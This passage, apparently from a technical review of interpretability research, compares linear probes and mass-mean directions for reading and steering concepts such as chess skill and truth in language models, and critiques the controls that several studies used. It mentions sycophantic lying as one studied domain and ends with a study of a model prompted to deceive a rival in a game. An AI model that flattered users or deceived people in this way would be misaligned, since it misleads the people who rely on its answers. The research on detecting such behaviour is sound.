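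To edit skill, he took the average activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. This mass-mean direction requires no trained classifier. He added it at every character of the game record to raise skill and subtracted it to lower skill, choosing edit strengths that kept more than 98% of moves legal. He then had the models play Stockfish from the normal starting position and from positions reached by 20 random moves. The table gives the score over 5,000 games per setting, counting a draw as half a win.

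| Model and start | No edit | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

Raising the estimated skill helped only a little in games that began from the normal starting position. The larger model gained 2.7 percentage points, which is about three standard errors, and Karvonen had selected the best settings. He suggests there was little room for improvement because the average player in the training data, rated 1690, was already stronger than the model.

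The gains were much larger after random openings. Karvonen suggests that 20 random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts weak moves for the rest of the game. Adding the skill direction would then correct its estimate of the players' skill and restore ability it already had. In the larger model, the edit regained half of the drop from 69.6% to 16.7%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low skill. This is consistent with his explanation, but the probe was trained only on ordinary games and had to choose between two classes, so it might have classified any unfamiliar game as low skill.

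A vector from the skill probe raised the larger model's score after random openings to 42.2%, almost as much as the difference between class averages did. Karvonen's figures for lowering skill conflict with his statement that the class averages were more successful in all the skill tests. From a normal start, the probe's vector reduced the larger model's score to 7.9%, while the difference between class averages reduced it to 11.9%.

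### Exact and loose predictions

Removing a piece changes which moves are legal. The piece can no longer move, other pieces may pass through its square, and if it was shielding the king, moves that ignore the resulting check become illegal. A short program can check whether each sampled move is legal on the changed board. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be very unlikely to produce moves that are.

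Pushing along a direction that represents skill should make the model play better, but a direction could do this without representing skill. Games between strong players may differ from other games in their openings or in how orderly the positions look, so pushing the model towards "ordinary game" after a random opening could also improve its play. Karvonen acknowledges that the probe may have found a feature that only correlates with skill. The drop in score when he lowered skill is even weaker evidence, because almost any damage to a chess model makes it play worse, and a model can lose nearly every game while making only legal moves. Testing a random vector of the same length would have shown how much of the drop was due to damage, but he reports no such control for skill.

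Even a random control may not be enough. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines a chess transformer with 270 million parameters that predicts the value of moves. A linear probe accurately detected pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its own king to attack. Editing along the pin direction changed the model's value predictions, though it rarely changed the recommended move. But an edit of the same strength along a direction for a broader concept, a king in line with a rook, bishop or queen, changed the value predictions more, even though that direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction. Comparing the pin edit only with a random one would not have revealed this, because a random vector is unlikely to affect anything the network reads, whereas a direction for a related concept may well do so.

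Models that receive the players' ratings as an input could provide a stricter test of skill. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies one such model, Maia-2, which predicts human moves and has a learned vector for each of 11 rating categories. Its successor, Maia-3, places all ratings on one straight line, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes. For a rating k, the input vector is

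e_k = e_weak + (k/5000)(e_strong − e_weak)

so raising the rating by 100 points always adds one fiftieth of the same difference. A researcher could find a skill direction inside such a model with a probe, edit along it, and compare the predicted moves with those the model gives when its rating input changes. The edit would then have to reproduce a particular set of move probabilities in each position, and a general improvement in play would no longer be enough.

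## Truth directions: probes of similar accuracy with unequal effects

Edits to a model's representation of a statement's truth are easier to score than edits to its representation of a chess player's skill. A researcher can have a language model label statements TRUE or FALSE, edit the activations to represent the opposite truth value, and check whether the label changes. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran this test on the open LLaMA-2 models. Several kinds of linear probe were about equally accurate, but edits along their directions differed widely in how much they changed the labels.

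### The statements and where the model represents them

Marks and Tegmark generated simple statements from fixed templates, so that little varied within a dataset except the topic words and whether the statement was true. The last column of the table gives the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, assigns to its text.

| Dataset | Example | Correlation of truth with probability |
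|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China" (false) | .85 |
| Negated cities | The same template with "is not in" | −.63 |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" (false) | .95 |
| Negated Spanish translations | The same template with "does not mean" | −.89 |
| Larger than, smaller than | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false) | not reported |

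Adding "not" reverses the correlation because the model still assigns a high probability to the familiar word. After "The city of Paris is not in", it gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though "France" makes the statement false.

Another dataset, "likely", contains no factual statements. Marks and Tegmark had a language model write up to 100 tokens of text, then ended each text with either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable. A direction trained on these texts separates probable from improbable text, so it is a control for directions that are supposed to represent truth.

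They used whole-state patching to find where LLaMA-2 represents truth. The prompt contained two labelled examples and then the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They also ran the model with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and copied the activations from that run into the Chicago run, one layer and one token position at a time. After each copy, they recorded how far the model's output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE.

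Copying had a large effect at three groups of positions. The first was at the city's name, where the activations probably represent the city. The second was at the statement's final word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark inferred that the activations there store information about the whole statement, including whether it is true. The third was at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the answer word.

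The inserted activations came from another ordinary run, so the experiment is good evidence that the label normally depends on this location in the network. But patching copies everything stored there, so it can't show which property matters. To investigate this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on these activations and edited along the probes' directions.

### The edit and the normalized indirect effect

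They trained three kinds of probe. One was logistic regression. Another was contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels and looks for a direction along which statements with opposite truth values lie far apart. The last used the mass-mean direction, as Karvonen did for chess skill. With μ for the average activation of a class, it is

D = μ_true − μ_false

They scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights w, this gives the edit vector

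θ = w (w·D) ÷ (w·w)

For the mass-mean direction, θ is D itself. They added θ to the activations for false statements and subtracted it for true ones, at every layer and position in the middle group. As in Othello-GPT, these additions can accumulate, so the total shift may be larger than D.

All the edited statements were Spanish translations, which were not in any probe's training data. They were also all affirmative, so the scores don't show whether the edits would work on negated statements, even though some of the probes were trained on them.

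For each statement, the model's answer is P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). Let T be the average answer for true statements, F the average for false statements, and T′ and F′ the same averages after the edit. The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is then

false to true: (F′ − F) ÷ (T − F)

true to false: (T − T′) ÷ (T − F)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that F = −0.6 and T = 0.4. An edit that raises the average answer for false statements to 0.17 has an NIE of 0.77, and one that raises it to −0.47 has an NIE of 0.13. The NIE measures the shift in the average answer as a fraction of the gap between F and T, not the share of statements whose label changed. The average answer here would switch from FALSE to TRUE at an NIE of 0.6. The NIE exceeds 1 if the edit raises the average above T.

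### Similar accuracy, different effects

| Training data | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
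| Cities and negated cities | CCS | .31 | .73 | .55 | .96 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| Larger than | Mass-mean | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Mass-mean | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Larger than and smaller than | CCS | .08 | .17 | .57 | 1.02 |
| Likely | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
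| Likely | Mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

In the 13B model, the logistic regression direction trained on cities closed 13% of the gap for false statements and 19% for true ones. The mass-mean direction from the same data closed 77% and 90%. Adding negated cities to the training data increased the share of the gap that each direction closed, but the mass-mean direction's share remained much larger.

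The difference is much smaller in the 70B model. Averaged over the four factual training sets, logistic regression scores .58 from false to true and .99 from true to false, compared with .68 and .97 for the mass-mean direction. Marks and Tegmark don't explain why the gap narrows. The two models may not be strictly comparable, because in the 70B model the middle group of activations appeared when patching statements about cities but not when patching the Spanish translations that the edits changed.

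Accuracy doesn't explain the large differences between the probes' effects in the 13B model. According to Marks and Tegmark, all the probe types classified the Spanish translations with very similar accuracy. After training on both kinds of number comparison, for example, every type was more than 95% accurate on the translations, but their false-to-true effects in the 13B model were .07, .08 and .26.

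A more accurate probe can even have a smaller effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" training data made the probes more accurate on the Spanish translations, but the mass-mean direction's false-to-true effect in the 13B model fell from .71 to .26. In the 70B model, the mass-mean direction from cities and negated cities was a poor probe but had the largest false-to-true effect of any direction.

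### The "likely" control

In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction from the "likely" texts scored .70 from false to true and .54 from true to false, though it should have had little effect if the edits worked by changing truth. Its false-to-true score is higher than those of seven of the ten directions trained on factual statements, and close to the .77 of the mass-mean direction from cities.

Some of this could be damage. If an edit simply destroyed the information about truth, the model would give the same average answer for true and false statements. The two NIE scores could each still be substantial, as the sum of the formulas shows:

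sum of the two scores = 1 + (F′ − T′) ÷ (T − F)

When F′ equals T′, the scores add up to exactly 1, for example .70 and .30. A sum above 1 means that the edited false statements got higher answers than the edited true ones. Losing information alone would not cause this.

In the 13B model, the sum is 1.67 for the mass-mean direction from cities and 1.24 for the one from "likely". The "likely" direction therefore also reversed the order of true and false statements, but by much less. In the 70B model, the sum for the "likely" direction is only 0.95, so damage could account for the whole result. Marks and Tegmark report no random control, which would have measured the damage directly.

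Marks and Tegmark suggest that the "likely" direction works because truth and probability are strongly correlated among the Spanish translations (r = .95). This explains why a probe trained on "likely" can classify those statements accurately, and why the same probe does worse than chance on datasets where the correlation is negative. It doesn't fully explain the effect of the edit, which changes the label only if later layers respond to the edited direction when they choose between TRUE and FALSE. Marks and Tegmark list the strength of this control among the questions they couldn't answer.

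The later layers could respond to the edit for at least two reasons. The model might judge these statements partly by how plausible they sound, in which case the edit changes a variable the model normally uses, but that variable is plausibility rather than truth. Or the mass-mean direction from "likely" might contain some of the model's truth direction, perhaps because both separate text that fits its context from text that doesn't. Removing the "likely" component from the cities direction and repeating the edit would show how much of the .77 depends on what the two directions share.

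Negated statements would provide a stricter test, because false ones are usually more probable than true ones. Editing along a direction that represents truth should still make the model label the false ones TRUE, but there is no obvious reason why a direction that represents only probability would do so. Both predictions are the same for affirmative statements, and later work that separates truth from polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated) began from this problem.

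### Why the best direction for reading can be poor for editing

A small example shows how logistic regression can find an accurate direction that edits badly. Place the average false statement at (0, 0) and the average true statement at (1, 0), so that D = (1, 0). Give both classes a normal distribution with the same covariance:

Σ = ((1, 0.9), (0.9, 1))

The classes differ only in the first coordinate. The second has the same average in both, but within each class it rises and falls almost in step with the first. It therefore shows how much of the first coordinate is noise, and a classifier can subtract that noise. The best linear classifier uses the weights

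w = Σ⁻¹D, which is proportional to (1, −0.9)

| Direction for reading | Distance between class averages | Standard deviation within a class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| w = (1, −0.9) | 1 | 0.44 | 87% |

As an edit, w moves the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with truth. Scaled by Marks and Tegmark's rule, the edit vector is

θ = w ÷ 1.81 = (0.55, −0.50)

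The edit moves the first coordinate only 55% of the way from false to true and lowers the second by half a standard deviation. If the rest of the network uses only the first coordinate, the edit has 55% of the intended effect. The probe's output still changes by as much as it would for a full move from false to true, because w·θ = w·D = 1. A validation probe trained on the same data would learn the same w, so it could also wrongly indicate that the edit is complete.

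The mass-mean direction D doesn't have this problem. If a later component computes a weighted sum r·x, that sum differs by r·D between the average false statement and the average true one. Adding D to x changes the sum by exactly this amount for every r. Adding θ changes it by r·θ, which is the right amount only for some components, such as one that uses the probe's own weights.

This argument has limits, since later layers are nonlinear and D includes everything that differs on average between the two classes. If the true statements in a dataset are also more probable, adding D shifts a statement's representation toward both truth and high probability. The mass-mean direction avoids features that vary only within a class, but it can't separate truth from a feature that correlates with it.

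Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues had described the same problem in brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, so both get equally large weights even though the second contains none of that signal. They warn that a surgeon who treated such weights as a map of brain function could cut in the wrong place.

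Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the way the signal appears across the channels a pattern. For a single signal, multiplying the filter by the covariance of the data gives the pattern, up to scale. In the example above,

Σw = (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0)

which points along D. (The covariance of all the data, with both classes together, gives the same direction.) A researcher with an accurate probe can therefore recover a better candidate for editing without training anything new. That candidate still needs a causal test.

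### Tuning the strength of each edit

Part of the gap in the 13B model may come from the way Marks and Tegmark scaled the directions. Their rule makes θ the projection of D onto the probe's direction, so an edit along w is shorter than D whenever the two directions differ. The share of the mass-mean shift that it achieves along D is

cos²(w, D)

In the small example this is 0.55, but at a cosine of 0.4 it would be only 0.16. A logistic regression direction might therefore have looked weak because the push was too small.

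In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) avoided this by tuning the strength of the edit separately for each direction. They wanted LLaMA-7B to answer more truthfully on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They trained a probe on the output of every attention head, chose the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted their outputs at each generated token. The score in the table multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model can't do well by answering "I have no comment" every time. The last column measures how much the edit changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

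| Direction | Best strength (standard deviations) | Truthful × informative | Change on ordinary text (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mass-mean | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Editing along the mass-mean direction raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the direction given by the probe's weights. The random direction barely helped, even at a high strength. Each direction was used at its best strength, so the probe's smaller gain wasn't because the edit was too weak. But the mass-mean edit changed the model's behavior on ordinary text more than four times as much as the probe edit did, so the comparison doesn't show which direction would raise the score more if both changed that behavior equally.

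In an appendix, Li, Patel and colleagues illustrate the likely cause with two elongated clouds of points. The best linear cut separates the clouds with 82.5% accuracy, but it isn't perpendicular to the line between their centres. They conclude that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that makes a model generate truthful text.

### Comparing directions at the same side effect

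Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the directions at an equal level of disturbance. They measured the average change in a model's next-word predictions after 200 neutral sentences and adjusted each edit until this change was the same. They also tested directions between the probe and the mass-mean direction, using the formula

w_λ, proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹D

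where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that makes full use of the covariance, as the best classifier does, and a very large λ gives D. The penalty that Emneby and colleagues used to improve their edits to people's birth years works in the same way. Applying the formula to the two-coordinate example shows the trade-off.

| λ | Direction | Reading accuracy | Share of the shift along D under Marks and Tegmark's scaling |
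|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.9) | 87% | 55% |
| 1 | (2, −0.9) | 79% | 83% |
| 9 | (10, −0.9) | 71% | 99% |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 69% | 100% |

Sadeghi and Becker tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on truthfulness, using TruthfulQA questions, and on sentiment, using Yelp reviews. They measured reading by how often a direction scored a random positive example above a random negative one. The best directions did so 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mass-mean direction. For editing truthfulness, they measured how far the model's preference moved from the best false answer towards the true one. The direction at λ = τ, where τ is the average variance per dimension, was at or close to the best for reading. The table gives its editing effect as a share of the mass-mean direction's.

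| Concept | Model | Original texts | Same text for reading and editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | .21 | .29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | .25 | .19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | .64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | Llama | .76 | .22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | .79 | .34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | .54 |

With the original texts, the probe direction therefore had only 21–64% of the mass-mean direction's effect on truthfulness, even when both had the same side effect. The probe direction did much better on sentiment, and some directions between the two outperformed the mass-mean direction by 27–56%. But in the sentiment runs, the directions came from up to 120 words of a review, while the edits acted on a prompt with only the first 24 words and an unfinished closing sentence. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short prompt for both, the probe direction became much weaker, and the advantage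 of the directions between the two disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

Gemma is an exception on truthfulness. With the same text for reading and editing, its probe direction had a larger effect than the mass-mean direction, mostly because the mass-mean effect fell to about a third of its earlier size once the prompt no longer included an instruction. Gemma's best direction for editing was still closer to the mass-mean end than its best direction for reading. This was true in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 cases in a separate test at ten depths in each model.

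Geometry accounts for much of the difference. The cosine between the λ = τ direction and the mass-mean direction was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the probe direction reached the same side effect at only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength. If the output responds only to movement along D, the effect should be the product of these two numbers. For truthfulness, this predicted 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Qwen, but the measured values were 0.21 and 0.25. In Gemma it predicted 0.33 but the measured value was 0.64, so directions perpendicular to D must also affect the output there.

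Marks and Tegmark's scaling could account for much of the gap in LLaMA-2-13B, where the logistic regression direction from cities had 17% and 21% of the mass-mean direction's effect. Squaring the same cosines gives a similar figure, 6–21% of the mass-mean shift, but the models and data differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. However, the comparison at equal side effects shows that a difference usually remains without the scaling.

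Sadeghi and Becker calculated their probe directions from the covariance formula, and directions from trained classifiers might behave differently. They also measured changes in a model's preference between answers, and such a change does not necessarily alter the answer the model gives. Their truthfulness directions came from the same dataset as the test questions, so unlike Marks and Tegmark, they did not test the directions on a different kind of statement.

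### When the choice of direction matters less

Logistic regression and mass-mean directions can nearly coincide. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine was 0.99 and 0.98 in the two models. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. With more overlap, a classifier gains more by tilting its direction to cancel noise.

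*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) assumes that every positive example equals its negative counterpart plus one constant vector. The argument for the mass-mean direction is strongest under this assumption, because the average difference then recovers that vector exactly, while a classifier's weights only approximate its direction. Real pairs also differ in other ways, and the average keeps any difference that consistently accompanies the label.

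A probe's accuracy can still help predict whether a dataset will yield a useful edit, even if the direction that best separates the dataset's two classes is the wrong one to add. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) edited along the mass-mean direction in 36 datasets. The edits were more reliable on datasets where the classes were easier to separate, whether the study measured separation along the mass-mean direction or along a classifier's direction.

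Probe weights don't always edit badly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it chose between conflicting instructions, such as whether to answer in JSON or plain text. The mass-mean direction with the covariance correction, equivalent to w in the small example, separated the cases best, but editing along it had a success score of only .156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four logistic regression probes, one for each type of conflict, scored .530. No single probe was responsible for this gain. Averaging may have cancelled the parts of each direction that only removed noise from its own dataset, though the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

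Choosing a different direction doesn't guarantee the intended effect, either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Its probes predicted whether the model would answer a question correctly. Adding the probe's weights or the mass-mean direction changed the outputs, but neither direction, nor any of five others chosen by different methods, consistently raised the number of correct answers on new questions. The evaluations were small, so they could have missed a modest improvement. But a model's chance of success may also depend on knowledge and computation that no single direction can supply, even one that predicts the result well.

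## Truth and negation: what edits show once polarity is separated

The statements that Marks and Tegmark edited were all affirmative, so the edits may have changed something that goes with truth only in affirmative statements. Probes had already raised this doubt, because those trained on affirmative statements alone failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation at a statement's last token as

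x = μ + tG + tpP

Here t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. G points from false to true for both polarities. P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

Bürger and colleagues fitted G and P to activations from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B and found a similar pair in five other models. Along G, a random true statement scored above a random false one 98% of the time. Along P, the true statement scored higher nearly always for affirmative statements and almost never for negated ones.

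| Statement | Example | Multiple of G (t) | Multiple of P (tp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| False, affirmative | Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| True, negated | Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 |
| False, negated | Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 if the claim would be true without the word "not". It is the product of truth and polarity, just as ownership in Othello is the product of colour and side to move. Othello-GPT seems to store only ownership linearly, whereas these language models seem to store both truth and the product that way.

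In affirmative statements t and tp are equal, so these statements alone can't train a probe to separate G from P. Suppose the probe learns the direction G + P, and the two vectors are perpendicular and have length one. True and false affirmative statements then score +2 and −2, but all negated statements score 0, so the probe can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones.

### What each edit should do

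Making a false statement true requires adding 2G + 2P if the statement is affirmative and 2G − 2P if it is negated. No single vector works for both, just as no single vector turns an Othello disc white on both players' turns.

Adding 2G alone to a false affirmative statement leaves the coefficient of P at −1. The edited activation then has the same coefficients of G and P as a true negated statement, but its μ is still that of an affirmative one. No ordinary statement produces that combination, so the model's answer depends on which of these components later layers use.

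The next table shows three possibilities for false statements. A positive score means that the model answers TRUE. In the first, later layers read only G. In the second, they read P and multiply it by the polarity, which they get from elsewhere in the activation. If they read P without the polarity, the model would mislabel every negated statement. In the third, they add twice the multiple of G to the multiple of P.

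| Edit | Reads G: affirmative | Reads G: negated | Reads P and polarity: affirmative | Reads P and polarity: negated | Reads 2G + P: affirmative | Reads 2G + P: negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Add 2G | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| Add 2P | −1 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Add 2G + 2P | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | +3 | +5 |
| Add 2G − 2P | +1 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

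Adding 2G + 2P makes the affirmative statement TRUE in all three cases. So if researchers learn a direction from affirmative statements and test it only on those, a successful edit can't show which of the three is right. Adding 2G alone is more informative, because it flips both affirmative and negated statements if the model reads G, and flips neither if the model reads P with the polarity.

The size of the effect distinguishes the first case from the third. If the model reads only G, adding 2G gives a normalized indirect effect of 1 for both polarities. If it reads 2G + P, the same edit moves the score by 4. The score gap between true and false statements is 6 for affirmative statements and 2 for negated ones, so the normalized effect is 0.67 for affirmative statements and 2 for negated ones.

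Marks and Tegmark's results hint that the labels don't depend on P. By the formula, their mass-mean direction from cities should be 2G + 2P, and the one from cities and negated cities together should be 2G. The second had the larger effect in both models and both directions of editing. If the labels depended on P, leaving it out should have weakened the edit. However, training on more varied statements may also have removed features peculiar to the first dataset, and that alone could have strengthened the edit.

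Number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" offer another test. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons separate along G but not along P. Fully flipping a comparison should need only 2G, and also adding P should make no difference if the model uses only G.

Erasing G and P would be a weaker test. When Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from statements about cities, a new linear probe could still tell true from false. The probe failed on other topics, so it probably relied on features specific to cities. A model that still answered correctly after such an erasure might be using these features.

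Bürger and colleagues ran no edits but suggest them as future work. Two of the four later studies discussed below include negated statements, but only one tests its edits on them. That study's main scores combine results for negated and affirmative statements, so they cannot distinguish between the columns of the table.

### A general direction that made answers slightly worse

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that separate truth from falsehood across definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction, ethics and several kinds of lying. One kind was sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

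They adapted INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its direction. They first trained classifiers on all the domains together, which gave general directions. After removing these, they trained classifiers on each domain separately. The resulting directions worked well on their own domain but were mostly near chance on the others.

For the edit, they used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

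log P(correct) − log P(wrong)

before and after adding −2 times a direction to the output of the MLP in layer 15. The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered it even more.

These effects are small. A rise of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 1.05, and a fall of 0.07 multiplies it by 0.93. The changes were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on the questions where the model was already most confident, and almost zero on those where it had favoured the wrong answer. The effective directions mainly lowered the probability of the wrong answer, whereas the general direction raised both answers' probabilities and raised the wrong answer's more.

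Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. The general direction would then be useful for detecting falsehoods but not for correcting them. They also point out that the test questions were factual, while the general direction had to fit sycophancy too.

INLP's use of classifier weights may also have lowered the score. These weights can be much worse for editing than for reading, as the comparisons with mass-mean directions showed. A mass-mean direction from the same combined data might have scored higher.

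Ying and colleagues had a language model make false statements from true ones, sometimes by adding "not" and sometimes by changing a word or number. If the true statements are all affirmative and a quarter of the false ones are negated, the formula gives a mass-mean direction of 2G + 1.5P, plus a component for polarity itself. A "truth" direction computed from such data therefore partly represents the absence of "not".

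The edits used only one strength and one sign. If later layers use a direction to represent truth, adding +2 times the direction should lower the score where −2 raised it, whereas damage would tend to lower the score with either sign. The fall of 0.07 could therefore come from damage, a direction that mixes truth with other variables, or a strength that suited the other directions better.

### What a random direction can rule out

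Ying and colleagues also report no results for random directions, so it is hard to judge how large 0.05 is. Both results would be remarkable if random vectors of the same length typically changed the score by 0.005, but neither would be if they typically changed it by 0.1 in either direction.

One random vector is not enough, because its effect could be unusually large or small. Researchers can draw many and check how often a random vector does at least as well as the tested direction. A direction that was itself random would have a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random vectors, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of beating 999.

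Some researchers also make the random vectors perpendicular to the tested direction, so the control has no component along it. This changes little in practice, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01.

The bigger problem is that random vectors can be too weak a control. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector points mostly along directions where they hardly vary. Later layers may barely respond to changes in those directions. One stricter control is to shuffle the true and false labels and recompute the mass-mean direction. This gives a vector built from real differences between statements but with no consistent relation to truth. It is usually shorter than the original vector, so it has to be scaled up to the same length.

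For truth and negation, the most useful control is P. It is a real feature of the same statements, and a probe reads it as accurately as G on affirmative ones. If adding 2G flips negated statements to TRUE and adding P scaled to the same length does not, the flip can't come from the size of the push or from disturbing statements in general.

### Correct answers against random tokens

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared tokens instead of directions in 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. Their statements concerned the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words, and about half were negated. They also included statements that a model should treat as neither true nor false because they were about invented things, such as a city that doesn't exist.

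They edited the activation just before the word that completes the statement, for example after "The city of Riga is in". They added the direction in one run and subtracted it in another. Each time they recorded the change in log probability for the correct ending and for a random sequence of tokens of the same length. The effect specific to truth is then

(change for correct when added − change for correct when subtracted) − (change for random when added − change for random when subtracted)

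Suppose, with made-up numbers, that adding the direction raises the correct ending by 0.5 and the random one by 0.3, and subtracting it lowers them by 0.4 and 0.3. The result is (0.5 + 0.4) − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. An edit that raised or lowered all tokens equally would score zero. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divide the result by the unexplained variation and take the absolute value. They call this the normalized interaction effect (NIE), which is unrelated to the normalized indirect effect that Marks and Tegmark used.

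At the highest edit strength, the largest effect was 0.439, from the paper's own probe, which uses every token of a statement and learns separate directions for true, false and neither. The effect was 0.411 for the direction from Bürger and colleagues' classifier and 0.155 for the mean difference between true and false statements. The effect grew with the strength of the edit, as expected if later layers respond to the direction.

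The low score for the mean difference seems to contradict the earlier finding that mass-mean directions work best for edits, but the two results may agree if the edits in this study used a direction corrected for the covariance. The study's mean-difference classifier scores statements along such a direction, and directions of this kind classify statements well but work poorly for edits.

Taking the absolute value makes small scores hard to interpret. A direction that lowered the correct ending relative to the random one would score as well as one that raised it. Chance variation around zero also becomes positive, so the average is above zero even for a direction with no consistent effect. The score of 0.155 therefore needs comparing with the score random directions would get from the same calculation.

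Random tokens are also an easy baseline to beat. A direction that only made the model more likely to name some country after "Riga is in" would raise the probability of "Latvia" more than that of a random string. Comparing "Latvia" with "Estonia" would rule this out, and Ying and colleagues make this kind of comparison by using wrong answers of the same type.

Moreover, "The city of Riga is in" is neither true nor false yet, a point Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad stress when they criticize other probes. Their edit therefore tests whether adding the direction makes the model complete the statement correctly, rather than reversing the truth of a statement the model has already processed. This means the table of predicted labels doesn't directly apply.

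Scoring the two polarities separately would still be informative. If P represents whether the claim without "not" is true, adding P should favour "Latvia" after both "Riga is in" and "Riga is not in", which would make the first sentence true and the second false. Adding G should favour a correct ending in both cases.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also report that their directions for "true" and "false" are far from opposite, and they conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as two ends of one axis. If so, subtracting a truth direction would not be the same as adding falsehood. But their training method would produce this result even if the two were exact opposites. Put the average true statement at D, the average false one at −D and the average "neither" statement at N, perpendicular to D. The difference between each class and the average of the other two is

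true: 1.5D − 0.5N

false: −1.5D − 0.5N

Both contain −0.5N, because each probe must also exclude the "neither" statements. The cosine similarity is −0.8 if N is as long as D, and 0 if N is three times as long. Their probes are not simple differences of averages, but they are used for the same task. A direct test would be to train a probe on only true and false statements, then add and subtract its vector and check whether the effects mirror each other.

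### Perfect decoding and almost no steering

The clearest case of a direction that can be read perfectly but works badly for editing comes from a game in which a model has to deceive. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally but give the opposite value to a rival. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two values, so a probe can't find the answer just by reading which letter the model is about to produce.

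The true bit and the required answer are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival. A probe trained only on ally trials can't distinguish the true bit from the required answer, just as a probe trained on affirmative statements can't distinguish G from P. Jayabahu also draws this comparison, with the rival in the role of "not".

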